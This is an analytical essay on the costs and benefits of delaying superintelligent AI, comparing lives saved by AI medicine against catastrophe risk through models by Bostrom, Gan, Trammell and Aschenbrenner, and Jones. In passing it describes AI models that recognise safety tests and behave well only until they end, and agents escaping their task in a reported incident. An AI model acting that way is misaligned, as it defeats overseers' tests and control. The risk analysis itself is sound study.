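Saving a life postpones a death, but for how long varies a great deal. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the deaths from each cause and the years of life lost to it. Dividing the years by the deaths gives about 12 years for each death from dementia, 23 for diabetes and 85 for birth defects. The paper counts lost years against a long standard lifespan, so these figures are probably too high for old people with several illnesses. For example, someone cured of dementia at 85 may die of heart failure at 87.

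If ordinary cures gave people 20 more years on average, a one-year delay would mean losing about 600 million years of life in the optimistic case and 25 million in the cautious one. Neither total includes relief from illnesses that ruin lives without ending them. Amodei points out that hundreds of millions of people have a very low quality of life because of conditions such as depression, addiction and schizophrenia. If AI helped to cure these, counting only deaths would miss much of the harm of a delay.

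Full rejuvenation would change the totals far more. With Bostrom's figure of about 1,400 years of life after a successful superintelligence, each person who died just before the treatment arrived would lose 70 times as many years as in the 20-year case, and thirty million deaths would mean about 42 billion lost years of life. Amodei's lifespan of 150 years would give a total between these two, although he thinks that people who lived that long might survive until medicine could extend their lives further.

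There is much less evidence for gains of this size than for ordinary cures. Amodei notes that some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50% and that some turtles live for 200 years. He also notes that human life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, though he acknowledges that much of that increase came from preventing deaths in childhood. Slowing ageing would take different methods. Amodei and Teslo agree that testing such methods quickly would require reliable early measures of ageing.

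Anyone who includes rejuvenation in the estimate should therefore multiply the gain by the chance that the treatment works. Even a 10% chance of 1,400 more years adds 140 years on average, seven times the gain from ordinary cures. So the estimate in life-years can depend mostly on a treatment that nobody has yet shown to work in people.

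## Estimating how much risk a delay removes

Delay prevents deaths from catastrophe only if it makes catastrophe less likely. A 50% chance that would still be 50% after a year's wait is no reason to wait, while halving a 5% chance is worth 200 million expected lives out of 8 billion. So the comparison needs two probabilities:

Risk removed by delay = catastrophe probability without the delay − catastrophe probability with it

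Most people who publish an estimate give a single number and don't say how far a delay would change it.

### What the published estimates measure

Surveys of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues (2025), which Gan cites, found median estimates of 5 to 10%. In 2022, Samotsvety Forecasting estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. The AI Futures Project uses 75% in its worked example. Among individual safety researchers, Hubinger estimates around 10% within a decade and Geoffrey Irving about 50%, Time reported in October 2026.

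All of these estimates are judgements. The median of a survey of researchers is the middle answer, so a few extreme replies can't dominate it, but it hides how widely the replies differ. People who are good at building AI also aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects. Forecasting groups have a record on questions that have been settled, such as elections, but nobody has a record on extinction. Insiders like Hubinger know the systems best, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety.

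Part of the disagreement arises because the estimates answer different questions. Samotsvety's 25% covers the rest of the century and includes the chance that nobody ever builds a dangerous system. The AI Futures Project's 75% covers only the 18 months between the Automated Coder and AI that beats the top experts, and applies only if developers go through that period at full speed. Someone who accepted the 75% but saw only a one in three chance of such a sprint before 2100 would also arrive at 25%. The estimates also concern different events, since people could lose control of AI for good without everyone dying.

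The rest of the disagreement is about how hard AI is to control, and a high estimate of the risk doesn't by itself show how much a delay would help. One person may say 50% because they think developers are careless and rushed, in which case an extra year could help a great deal. Another may give the same figure because they think nobody has any idea how to control a mind far cleverer than ours, in which case a year would probably achieve little.

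The AI Futures Project is unusual in estimating the risk both with and without its proposed cap on risk. It thinks the cap would lower the risk from 75% to about 40%, a fall of about 35 percentage points. The estimate comes from people who favour pacing, and they offered it as an example.

### State risk and transition risk

How a delay affects risk depends on where the risk comes from. State risk builds up with the time spent at a given level of technology. For example, every year that two countries aim nuclear weapons at each other brings another chance of war. Transition risk comes from the step to a new level, such as training a model stronger than any before it. A slowdown adds years of state risk, and it reduces transition risk only if people use the time to make the next step safer.

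Accelerationists have a serious argument from state risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) points out that much of the earlier research treated technological stagnation as perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, stagnation prolongs our exposure to its risks.

Suppose that technology passes through three levels, spending ten years at each, and that the annual risk of catastrophe at these levels is 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.05%. The cumulative risk is 1% + 3% + 0.5% = 4.5%. If progress runs twice as fast, the world spends five years at each level and the cumulative risk falls to 2.25%.

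The general version replaces the three levels with a continuous scale. Call the level of technology *A*, the hazard rate at that level δ(*A*), and the speed of progress d*A*/d*t*. The time spent at each level is one divided by the speed, so

Cumulative risk = ∫ δ(*A*) ÷ (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

and the chance of surviving for ever is *e* raised to the power of minus that total. A higher speed makes the total smaller at every level it applies to. People living through the acceleration may not notice the benefit, because they reach the 0.3% level sooner and see the danger rise.

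The extreme case of delay is a permanent stop. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand. In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine sending the world back to 1924. The annual risk might have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

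This matters much less for a delay of a year. In the worked example, today's hazard is 0.1% a year and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Leaping ten years ahead adds 0.7 percentage points to that chance, so one year would add about 0.07. A year of safety work that reduced the risk from AI by a quarter of a percentage point would outweigh that gain.

### When speed stops making us safer

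The result also depends on two conditions that AI may not meet. The hazard has to fall towards zero eventually, since otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed. And the acceleration has to apply to everything that affects the hazard, including protective technology.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, however fast technology grows. The hazard at time *t* is the technology level divided by (1 + *t*)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, cumulative risk comes to 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as 1 + *t* to the power of 1.5, cumulative risk grows without limit, and the chance of survival is zero. Faster AI could easily resemble this example, because laws, treaties and safety tests won't automatically arrive sooner when models do.

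Transition risk behaves differently again. Suppose each new model carries the same chance of disaster no matter when someone builds it. Then building the models twice as fast doubles the risk per month but halves the number of months, so the total risk doesn't change. But if doubling the speed makes each month four times as dangerous, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one model before training the next, the total doubles. If each month becomes less than twice as dangerous, the total falls.

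The December 2025 version of the paper discusses this possibility in more detail. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, there is a speed that minimises total risk. That speed is above zero as long as any state risk exists, and according to the abstract it "may easily be high".

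The paper gives reasons not to stop technology forever and not to go slower than the safest speed. It doesn't establish that AI developers are now below that speed, and if they are above it, slowing down makes everyone safer. The business newsletter 2PM therefore went too far when it drew the lesson that danger has to be "outrun".

### Why richer societies might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's other argument for speed is that people should be willing to give up more consumption for safety as they become richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Danger might then rise early in growth and fall later. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution.

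In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a society's technology would let it consume an amount *A*, but it consumes only a share *x* of that and gives up the rest for safety. In the version they simulate, the hazard is proportional to *A* × *x*². If *A* doubles and *x* stays the same, the hazard doubles. But the society could instead halve *x*, which would keep its consumption at the original level and cut the hazard by half, because 2 × (½)² = ½.

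A planner who balances consumption against survival spends nothing on safety while society is poor, then spends more and more once it is rich. Faster growth makes that spending start sooner. It may also make people more careful now, because they have a better future to lose. In the simulation, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now, but that date isn't a forecast, because the numbers were chosen partly to give a clear illustration.

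Growth may be too slow for this to help with AI. The AI Futures Project expects the dangerous period to begin within a few years and to last 18 months at full speed, so most of the wealth would arrive after the danger.

The mechanism also depends on people making sensible choices. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that policy is optimal, and acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse the result. A wealthy firm in a race may still cut corners because it fears its rivals, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the risk from AGI depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a further problem, specific to AI. If people fix a powerful system's values before they realise that growth is raising the risk, the extra safety spending may never happen.

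Two conditions are more technical. First, safety spending must be effective enough to reduce the hazard while consumption stays level. Otherwise people can survive only by becoming ever poorer. Second, the value of extra consumption must fall quickly as consumption grows. If each doubling of consumption adds as much to welfare as the last one did, the planner never cuts the hazard fast enough, and catastrophe becomes certain in the long run.

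None of this is a case against regulating AI, as the paper itself says. It accepts safety measures that are well targeted and do little to slow general progress. A slowdown that exempts medical tools and the rest of the economy comes closest to that description.

### Weighing AI against the risks it might remove

Waiting also exposes people for longer to the other threats, such as nuclear war, that a safe superintelligence might contain. A simple rule puts the two sides together. If the only aim is humanity's survival, it is worth waiting another year as long as

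Fall in AI risk from the year's work > other extinction risk during the year × chance that the AI turns out safe

The chance that the AI turns out safe belongs in the rule because an AI that kills everyone gives no protection from anything else.

Suppose that the other risks add up to 0.1% a year and that safety research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year. If the AI risk is 5%, waiting another year removes 0.5 percentage points of it and adds slightly less than 0.1 points from the other risks, so waiting is clearly better. Once the AI risk has fallen to 1%, another year removes only 0.1 points, about as much as it adds, so it is time to go ahead. Getting from 5% to 1% at that pace would take about 15 years.

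When to end a delay depends heavily on how well safety research works. If research cuts the AI risk by half each year, the right time to go ahead is when the risk is between 0.1% and 0.2%. If it cuts the risk by only 1% each year, it would make sense to go ahead at about 9%. Less effective research is therefore a reason to accept more risk, because each year of waiting removes less of it.

The stopping point also depends on how much of the other risks a safe superintelligence would remove. The rule assumes it would remove all of them. If it would remove half, waiting does half as much harm and the stopping point falls to about 0.5%. A government that fears for its own survival may also have a different stopping point from humanity as a whole. If it sees a 1% chance each year that an enemy will destroy it, and expects superintelligence to prevent this, it could rationally go ahead at about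 9% when the rest of the world would want it to wait for 1%.

The rule leaves out people who die of ordinary disease during the delay. Bostrom's timing models include these deaths, which raises the estimated harm of waiting a good deal for people alive today.

### Gan's model of unknown safety productivity

Safety productivity is how much a month of safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe. In Gan's model, the regulator has to choose a rule without knowing safety productivity. The regulator would like to promise that the monthly hazard will never exceed a certain level and that no new level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The 12 months represent the time a foreign rival would need to catch up.

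In the model, a developer divides its computing power between customers, research that makes models stronger, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger of every later model. The hazard at any moment is

(State hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × *e*^(−safety knowledge)

where step hazard is the transition risk for each unit of capability gained. Waiting removes the step hazard for as long as it lasts, but the model already in use goes on being dangerous.

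Gan took the main numbers from the AI Futures Project: 18 months at full speed, a 75% risk, and a 40% risk with a safety regime. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculated that, for the pause to reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard each month, even though it gets only 5% of the computing power.

The arithmetic uses cumulative hazards because, unlike probabilities, they can be added together. A 75% probability is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. If that hazard falls by 8.3% a month, about 36% of it, or 0.493, remains after twelve months. Running the existing model during the pause adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% probability.

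Keeping both promises takes far more. By the end of development, the model's hazard without any safety knowledge would be about 57 times Gan's limit of 4.9% a month, so safety research has to halve it almost six times to bring it down to the limit. With every chip working on safety, one halving takes 2.9 months, so the research needs at least 17.2 months. Development can last 30 months at most, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. Since 17.2 months is about 57% of 30, no rule can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's fitted figure.

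In Gan's solution, the developer first spends 12 months putting all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original development schedule a year late. By then, development needs only an eighth of the computing power, so the rest can stay on safety. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted figure. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Gan could not determine whether any rule works between 57% and 69%.

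Most of the difference between 8% and 75% comes from how the developer uses its computing power. The table shows the catastrophe probability for several 12-month delays, with productivity set to its fitted value.

| Use of the 12 months and of the computing power afterwards | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|
| No delay, with 5% of computing power on safety | 75% |
| Safety stays at 5% throughout | 40% |
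| Safety also gets the computing power of the paused research, then returns to 5% | 15% |
| Safety gets everything, then returns to 5% | 9% |
| Safety gets everything, then all that development does not need | 2% |

Under the plan in the last row, customers receive no service until month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted figure, customers would lose about 4% under a plan with 7.5 months of learning, and the remaining risk would be 8%.

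The timing of the delay also matters. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months before AI beats the top experts. An early pause adds little risk because the first models are fairly safe, and its lessons make all later development safer. With safety at its usual 5%, a pause that begins after month 15.9 makes catastrophe more likely, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains to benefit from the lessons.

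Gan also tested a version of Bostrom's case for a late pause, in which research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. The best time to start the pause then moves to about month nine, but the gain is small. Starting then leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for starting at once.

If safety research achieves nothing, the effect on risk depends on the kind of slowdown. Limiting the computing power for research so that development takes a year longer raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer. A full 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because computing power accumulates during the pause and the developer then passes through the dangerous levels faster. The pause would lower the risk less, or even raise it, if faster progress made each step more dangerous, as people who worry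 about accumulated chips expect.

These results depend on assumptions, as Gan acknowledges. The estimate that safety research removes 8.3% of the hazard in a month comes from the AI Futures Project's figures of 75% and 40% and Gan's decision to treat the project's safety regime as a pause, not from observation. Gan's scenario also assumes that developers obey the rule and that early knowledge fully protects later models, and it leaves out any danger after AI has overtaken the top experts.

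A delay would remove less risk if the starting risk were lower. With the same productivity and a full-speed risk of 10%, the simple 12-month pause would reduce the risk to about 4%. That reduction is 6 percentage points instead of 35, but it would still save nearly 500 million lives in expectation.

### Would a five-year pause make much difference?

A five-year pause would last several times longer than any plausible American lead, so it would need an international agreement. If governments managed to reach one, how much safer would AI be afterwards?

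At Gan's fitted rate, a year of research removes about 64% of the later hazard. The example used above to weigh AI against other dangers had research removing 10% a year, and a pessimist might say 1%. Starting from a 20% catastrophe probability, and ignoring any danger during the pause, five years would bring very different results:

| Share of later hazard removed each year | Probability after five years |
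|---|---|
| 64% | about 0.1% |
| 10% | about 12% |
| 1% | about 19% |

People who expect a large fall in risk can point to how little developers now spend on safety. If safety research gets 5% of the computing power, as in Gan's scenario, many useful experiments have probably never been run. Amodei thinks safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with earlier, weaker ones. Five years would give researchers time to find out what happens inside those models and to discard methods that only seem to work.

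The pessimists' best point is that researchers can't study a model that doesn't exist. A method that controls today's systems may fail on one that can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 60 percentage points, but by only 44 if half of the knowledge gained is out of date by the end of development. If almost all of it were, the pause would lower the risk very little.

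Money and chips may help less than optimists hope. Gan assumes that giving safety research 20 times as much computing power makes it only 2.7 times as fast. Research on the same few models would probably also slow down over time. If the first year of a pause removed 64% of the hazard and progress then halved each year, 36% of the hazard would remain after one year and about 14% after five. The first year would be worth much more than the fifth, so someone could reasonably support a short pause and oppose a long one.

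The available evidence doesn't settle how much risk a delay removes. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a leading company's methods failed to keep its agents to their task. That could mean that the problem is very hard, or that the company moved too fast. A falling rate of bad behaviour in tests would be encouraging, though models might only have become better at passing the tests.

The most useful evidence would come from testing safety methods on models that the methods' inventors never saw. If a technique developed on one generation of models worked about as well on the next two, early research would probably be very valuable. If researchers had to start again with each generation, a long pause at today's level would look much less attractive. Gan likewise concludes that regulators most need to know how much safety research reduces the hazard and how well its results carry over to stronger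 models.

Until someone has measured this, a small chance that research is highly productive can still justify a delay. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10%, and a year of research has a one in ten chance of removing 64% of that risk and otherwise removes none. The expected reduction is 0.64 percentage points, or about 51 million lives. That is more than the 30 million deaths that a year's delay would cause on the optimistic estimate of AI medicine. However, the gain would disappear if there were an equal chance that the delay would give the lead to less careful developers and raise the risk by the same amount.

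## Comparing the two for people alive today

Bostrom compares the two sides in expected years of life instead of deaths. He asks when superintelligence should be launched, meaning put to use worldwide on a single day, to give people alive today the most years on average. His answer is usually soon, often with a short pause between building the system and launching it. That answer depends heavily on the death rate he assumes during the wait, which is more than three times the present rate.

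### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of a fatal heart attack. Surgery carries a much larger risk of death that day, but offers many healthy years if it works. Whether and when to have it depends on how much risk the patient can bear and whether a better surgeon will soon be available. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some writers have used, because people who refuse superintelligence will still die of something else, whereas refusing to play roulette keeps them safe.

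The comparison with surgery suits an individual better than a species, because other people live on when a patient dies. Bostrom sets this difference aside by considering only people now alive.

His first model allows two choices, launching today or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, with death rates held at a youthful level, the figure is about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives more years on average whenever

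(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means whenever *x* is below about 97%.

This doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable. At that risk, the average of 42 years combines a 97% chance of dying today with a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The 97% break-even point also depends on the assumption that success would bring very long lives. If success added only 20 years, the break-even point would be 33%.

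Bostrom notes that the catastrophe probability can stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. On that reading, the model does not distinguish between a 97% chance that everyone dies and a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Most people would call the second plan mass murder. A defender of the model could answer that going ahead with a risky technology is different from picking out billions of people to die. That is true, but anyone who gives this answer accepts that average years of life aren't all that matters.

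The model also leaves out the most obvious alternative, launching later. Even if launching now is better than never launching, waiting may be better still if the delay makes the launch safer.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model lets people choose the date. Before the launch, everyone faces a constant hazard of *m*₀ = 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch the hazard drops to *m*₁ = 1/1,400. The catastrophe probability starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r* as safety research advances, so a launch at time *t* carries a risk of *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*). If research removes 10% of the risk each year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The expected years of life from a launch at time *t* are

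*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*)) ÷ *m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*)) ÷ *m*₁

The first part is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years.

To find the best date, suppose that the current risk is *p* and people consider waiting slightly longer. For each year of waiting, they gain the year itself and a fall of *rp* in the risk, which is worth *rp* ÷ *m*₁ years of life. Against that, each person has a chance *m*₀ of dying first and losing the (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*₁ years that the launch would have given them on average. The gain and the loss are equal when

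*rp* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*), or *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

People should wait while the risk is above this threshold and launch when it gets there. The time it takes to fall that far is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough that the best choice is to launch at once.

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304, or about 19%. Someone who puts the risk below that should launch immediately. If the starting risk is 20%, the best wait is 0.7 years, and if it is 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years.

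If an immediate launch carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, it gives people 700 years on average. If they wait 9.4 years, 21% of them die of ordinary causes first, another 15% die in a catastrophe and 64% get the long life, for an average of about 910 years. So even though a 50% risk is far below the 97% break-even point, launching immediately would give each person over 200 fewer expected years than waiting.

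| Share of risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is below | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The first row shows that the launch-or-never model is the special case in which research achieves nothing. Very productive research also leads to a short wait, because it finishes the job quickly. The long waits come at rates in between, mostly at high starting risks. (For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's published table has 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.)

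The threshold follows the same logic as the earlier rule for weighing AI against other threats to humanity's survival. Binder published such a rule in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). Bostrom's model replaces the background risk of extinction with the rate at which individuals die, and most of the urgency in his paper comes from this substitution. In the earlier example, the background extinction risk was 0.1% a year, and it was worth waiting until the AI risk fell to about 1%. If 2.5% of people die each year and research proceeds at the same rate, it is worth waiting only until the AI risk falls to 19%.

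The timing hardly depends on the model's assumption that successful superintelligence would give people 1,400 years. If it gave them a million years, the threshold at 10% progress would rise from 18.6% to 19.2%. A longer life increases the loss from dying in a failed launch, but it increases the loss from dying while waiting for a successful one by about the same proportion. The threshold would fall to about 6%, however, if success gave people only 60 years.

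### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications, keeping each one as he adds the next. The table shows the best wait when research removes 10% of the risk each year.

| Version of the model | Risk 5% | Risk 20% | Risk 50% | Risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
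| And life after the launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And extra years are worth less and less | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future years weakens the case for launching. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years is worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years people already expect to live are worth 18. The risk at which launching now is no better than never launching therefore falls from 97% to 44%.

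If life after the launch is also better, people have a reason to hurry besides avoiding death, because each year of waiting is a year of worse life. This can reverse the effect of discounting. At a 50% risk, discounting at 3% lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years if life afterwards is no better than now. If life afterwards is twice as good, the same discounting shortens the wait from 9.2 to 6.7 years, because an impatient person dislikes putting off the improvement.

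A better life after the launch justifies launching sooner only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, with 3% discounting and 10% progress, launching at any risk above 34% would be a mistake, because waiting would raise the chance of reaching it at all.

The last complication is that the tenth extra year of life may matter more to someone than the thousandth. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, in which the value of a life is proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power of 0.74. Doubling that length multiplies the life's value by 1.67 rather than 2. A coin flip between doubling it and losing everything is therefore worth 0.83 times what the person already has, so they would decline it.

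This makes the best wait longer but still leaves a large risk. With every adjustment included and a starting risk of 50%, the best launch date for people now alive is 8.4 years away, when the chance of killing them all would be 20.6%.

### Why Bostrom favours a short, late pause

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate. Bostrom therefore splits the future into the period before AGI exists and the period from then until its developers deploy it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can work on the real system. In his scenarios, research removes risk at an annual rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5 or 10% for the next five years, and 2% after that.

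In one scenario AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, leaving about 30% when AGI arrives. The risk falls to 21% in the next 3.6 months and to 15% in the year after that. Progress then slows, so it is best to launch after a pause of 1.3 years. If the risk had started at 20%, it would have been 8% after 3.6 months, and it would have been best to launch then.

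Nearly half of the results in Bostrom's table of these scenarios are pauses of exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, because the two periods of fast progress he assumes end at those points. The model gives a good reason to pause for as long as work on the finished system remains unusually productive, but it can't show how long that will be.

Bostrom also considers hurrying the arrival of AGI. In the same scenario with a 20% starting risk, the best plan would be to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be 10% instead of 8%, but the launch would come four years sooner. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At an 80% starting risk, hurrying no longer helps in this scenario, and the best pause lasts three years. The advice also depends on late research being much more productive than early research. Gan assumed that early lessons would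 carry over to later models, and found that an early pause did more good.

Ordinary death rates may change around the time AGI arrives. Bostrom thinks they are more likely to rise than fall, because almost-general AI could spread biological weapons or provoke a war sooner than it could cure many people. If AGI already existed with a 20% risk, doubling the death rate would cut the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months in one scenario. With a 50% risk, a fall in the death rate to the level he expects after a successful launch would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

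Unlike in the earlier models, people in Bostrom's last version don't know the risk, and they learn about it from safety tests. The risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99%. Each time research has removed another fifth of it, developers run a test, and the system's probability of failing equals its current risk. By the first test the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. Under Bayes' rule (the standard way to revise a probability after new evidence), the average then falls to about 24% if the system passes and rises to about 64% if it fails.

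Passing one test is weak evidence that a system is safe, because a system with a 40% chance of killing everyone passes more often than not. Several passes in a row are much better evidence. In the scenario with AGI five years away and 10% progress until then, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In some other scenarios they bring the launch forward, so tests can move the launch in either direction, while a fixed date can't.

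These tests are crude, but their results depend only on how dangerous the system is. A pass would mean less if the system could recognise a test. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

### A death rate three times too high

Bostrom's model assumes a constant 2.5% risk of death each year. This gives people 40 more years on average, but it puts too many deaths in the near future. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76%. At 2.5%, more than 200 million would die in the first year. Far fewer people would therefore die during a short wait than the model implies.

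Using 0.76% in his simplest timing formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the launch threshold at 10% progress from 19% to 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait grows from 0.7 years to about 11 years.

That arithmetic is rough for long delays. A constant death rate of 0.76% a year would give people another 130 years on average, which is absurd, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. A better approximation starts the rate at 0.76% and raises it by 3.7% a year, which brings the average back to 40 years. The rule for when to launch stays the same, with the death rate at that time in place of *m*₀.

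| Starting risk | Wait at a constant 2.5% | Wait at a constant 0.76% | Wait at 0.76%, rising with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 4.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 20% | 0.7 years | 11 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20 years | 15 years |

Anyone who puts the risk between 6% and 19% and thinks research removes a tenth of it each year should therefore wait, although by Bostrom's formula they should launch at once. Hubinger's figure of 10% is within that range.

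The correction matters less for the short pause before deployment. In the phased scenario with AGI five years away, a constant hazard of 0.76% still lengthens the best pause from 3.6 months to 1.3 years when the starting risk is 20%, and from 1.3 years to about three years when it is 50%. The other reasons to hurry are discounting and the hope of a better life, neither of which depends on the death rate.

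Accelerationists can fairly point out that even with the correction, delay isn't always justified. If research removed only 1% of the risk each year, the launch threshold with a constant 0.76% would be 39%, which is lower than Bostrom's 69% but still very high. If the risk were 5% and fell by a tenth each year, there would still be no reason to wait.

Bostrom doesn't make this correction, but other parts of his paper support it. The waits he calculates get longer when he lowers the death rate, and he says that young and healthy people can wait longer than the old and the sick. This conflict between the groups' interests also raises questions of fairness.

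### What the years of life leave out

The strongest complaints about the paper concern its scope. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom tell anyone alarmed by the results that they are only the consequences of one moral view, not recommendations. Häggström thinks an author is responsible for which view he works out first, particularly if disaster could arrive before he gets to the others.

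In the discussion that followed the paper, Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct and wouldn't endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which different ethical theories each have some votes. If ethics is complicated, it makes sense to study one part at a time.

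This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker one of how the paper presents the results. The title says the paper is about existing people, and the conclusion says the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy. But the paper also states without qualification that surgery is the right comparison and roulette the wrong one, which is a claim about the whole choice. A reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said he was not especially good at staying on message.

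A second objection is that, even if we consider only people now alive, they want more than years of healthy life. They also want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Häggström suspects that the average person, if asked, wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, and people often answer strange hypothetical questions badly. But the difficulty of measuring people's wishes isn't a good enough reason for a planner to override them for the sake of life expectancy.

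Bostrom considers the wishes one at a time. He thinks concern for children and grandchildren, which is a reason to wait, may roughly cancel concern for ageing parents, which is a reason to hurry. He expects that AI could make the world easier to understand, since most people already can't explain the devices and institutions they depend on. He says the wish that the world should not end belongs in an analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, which he left for possible later work.

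The last answer concedes a lot. A woman who hopes her family will continue after her death exists now, so a view that counts existing people's interests could easily count that hope. Concern for her ageing parents doesn't cancel out the hope, because they probably share it. Measuring interests in years of life leaves it out, but a person-affecting view doesn't have to use that measure.

A reader of the paper illustrated the point by imagining that people in 1800 had been offered a 4% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 96% chance of immediate extinction. Under the launch-or-never calculation, they should have accepted, and almost certainly nobody would be here now. Defenders of the measure replied that people's behaviour shows little concern for distant generations, citing falling birth rates and politics that is almost entirely about the living. But people can care less about the future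 than about their own families and still care a good deal about whether there is a future.

To allow roughly for this concern, suppose that each person values humanity's survival of the launch as much as 140 years of their own life. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, with his annual death rate of 2.5% and safety progress of 10% a year, the risk below which people should launch at once then falls slightly, from 19% to 17%. If they value survival as much as the full 1,400 years, the threshold falls to 10%. Using today's death rate of 0.76% as well lowers it to about 3%.

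## Adding income growth and aversion to risk

Accelerationists expect AI to make people much richer as well as healthier. Bostrom's models allow for this only roughly, by assuming that life after superintelligence might be twice as good. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. His answer depends mostly on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and on whether AI also helps them live longer.

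### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's first model, society has an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs. Each year also brings a 1% chance of human extinction. Society decides in advance how many years, *T*, to run the AI. Jones simplifies the mathematics by assuming that all the growth and risk then arrive at once and that, if humanity survives, consumption stays constant from then on.

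Let *u*(*c*) be the well-being a person gets from a year at consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. Call the growth rate *g*, the yearly extinction risk δ and today's consumption *c*₀. The best *T* is the one that maximises

*e*^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀*e*^(*gT*))

Setting the derivative to zero gives the rule for when to stop:

*u*(*c*) ÷ [*c* × *u*′(*c*)] = *g* ÷ δ

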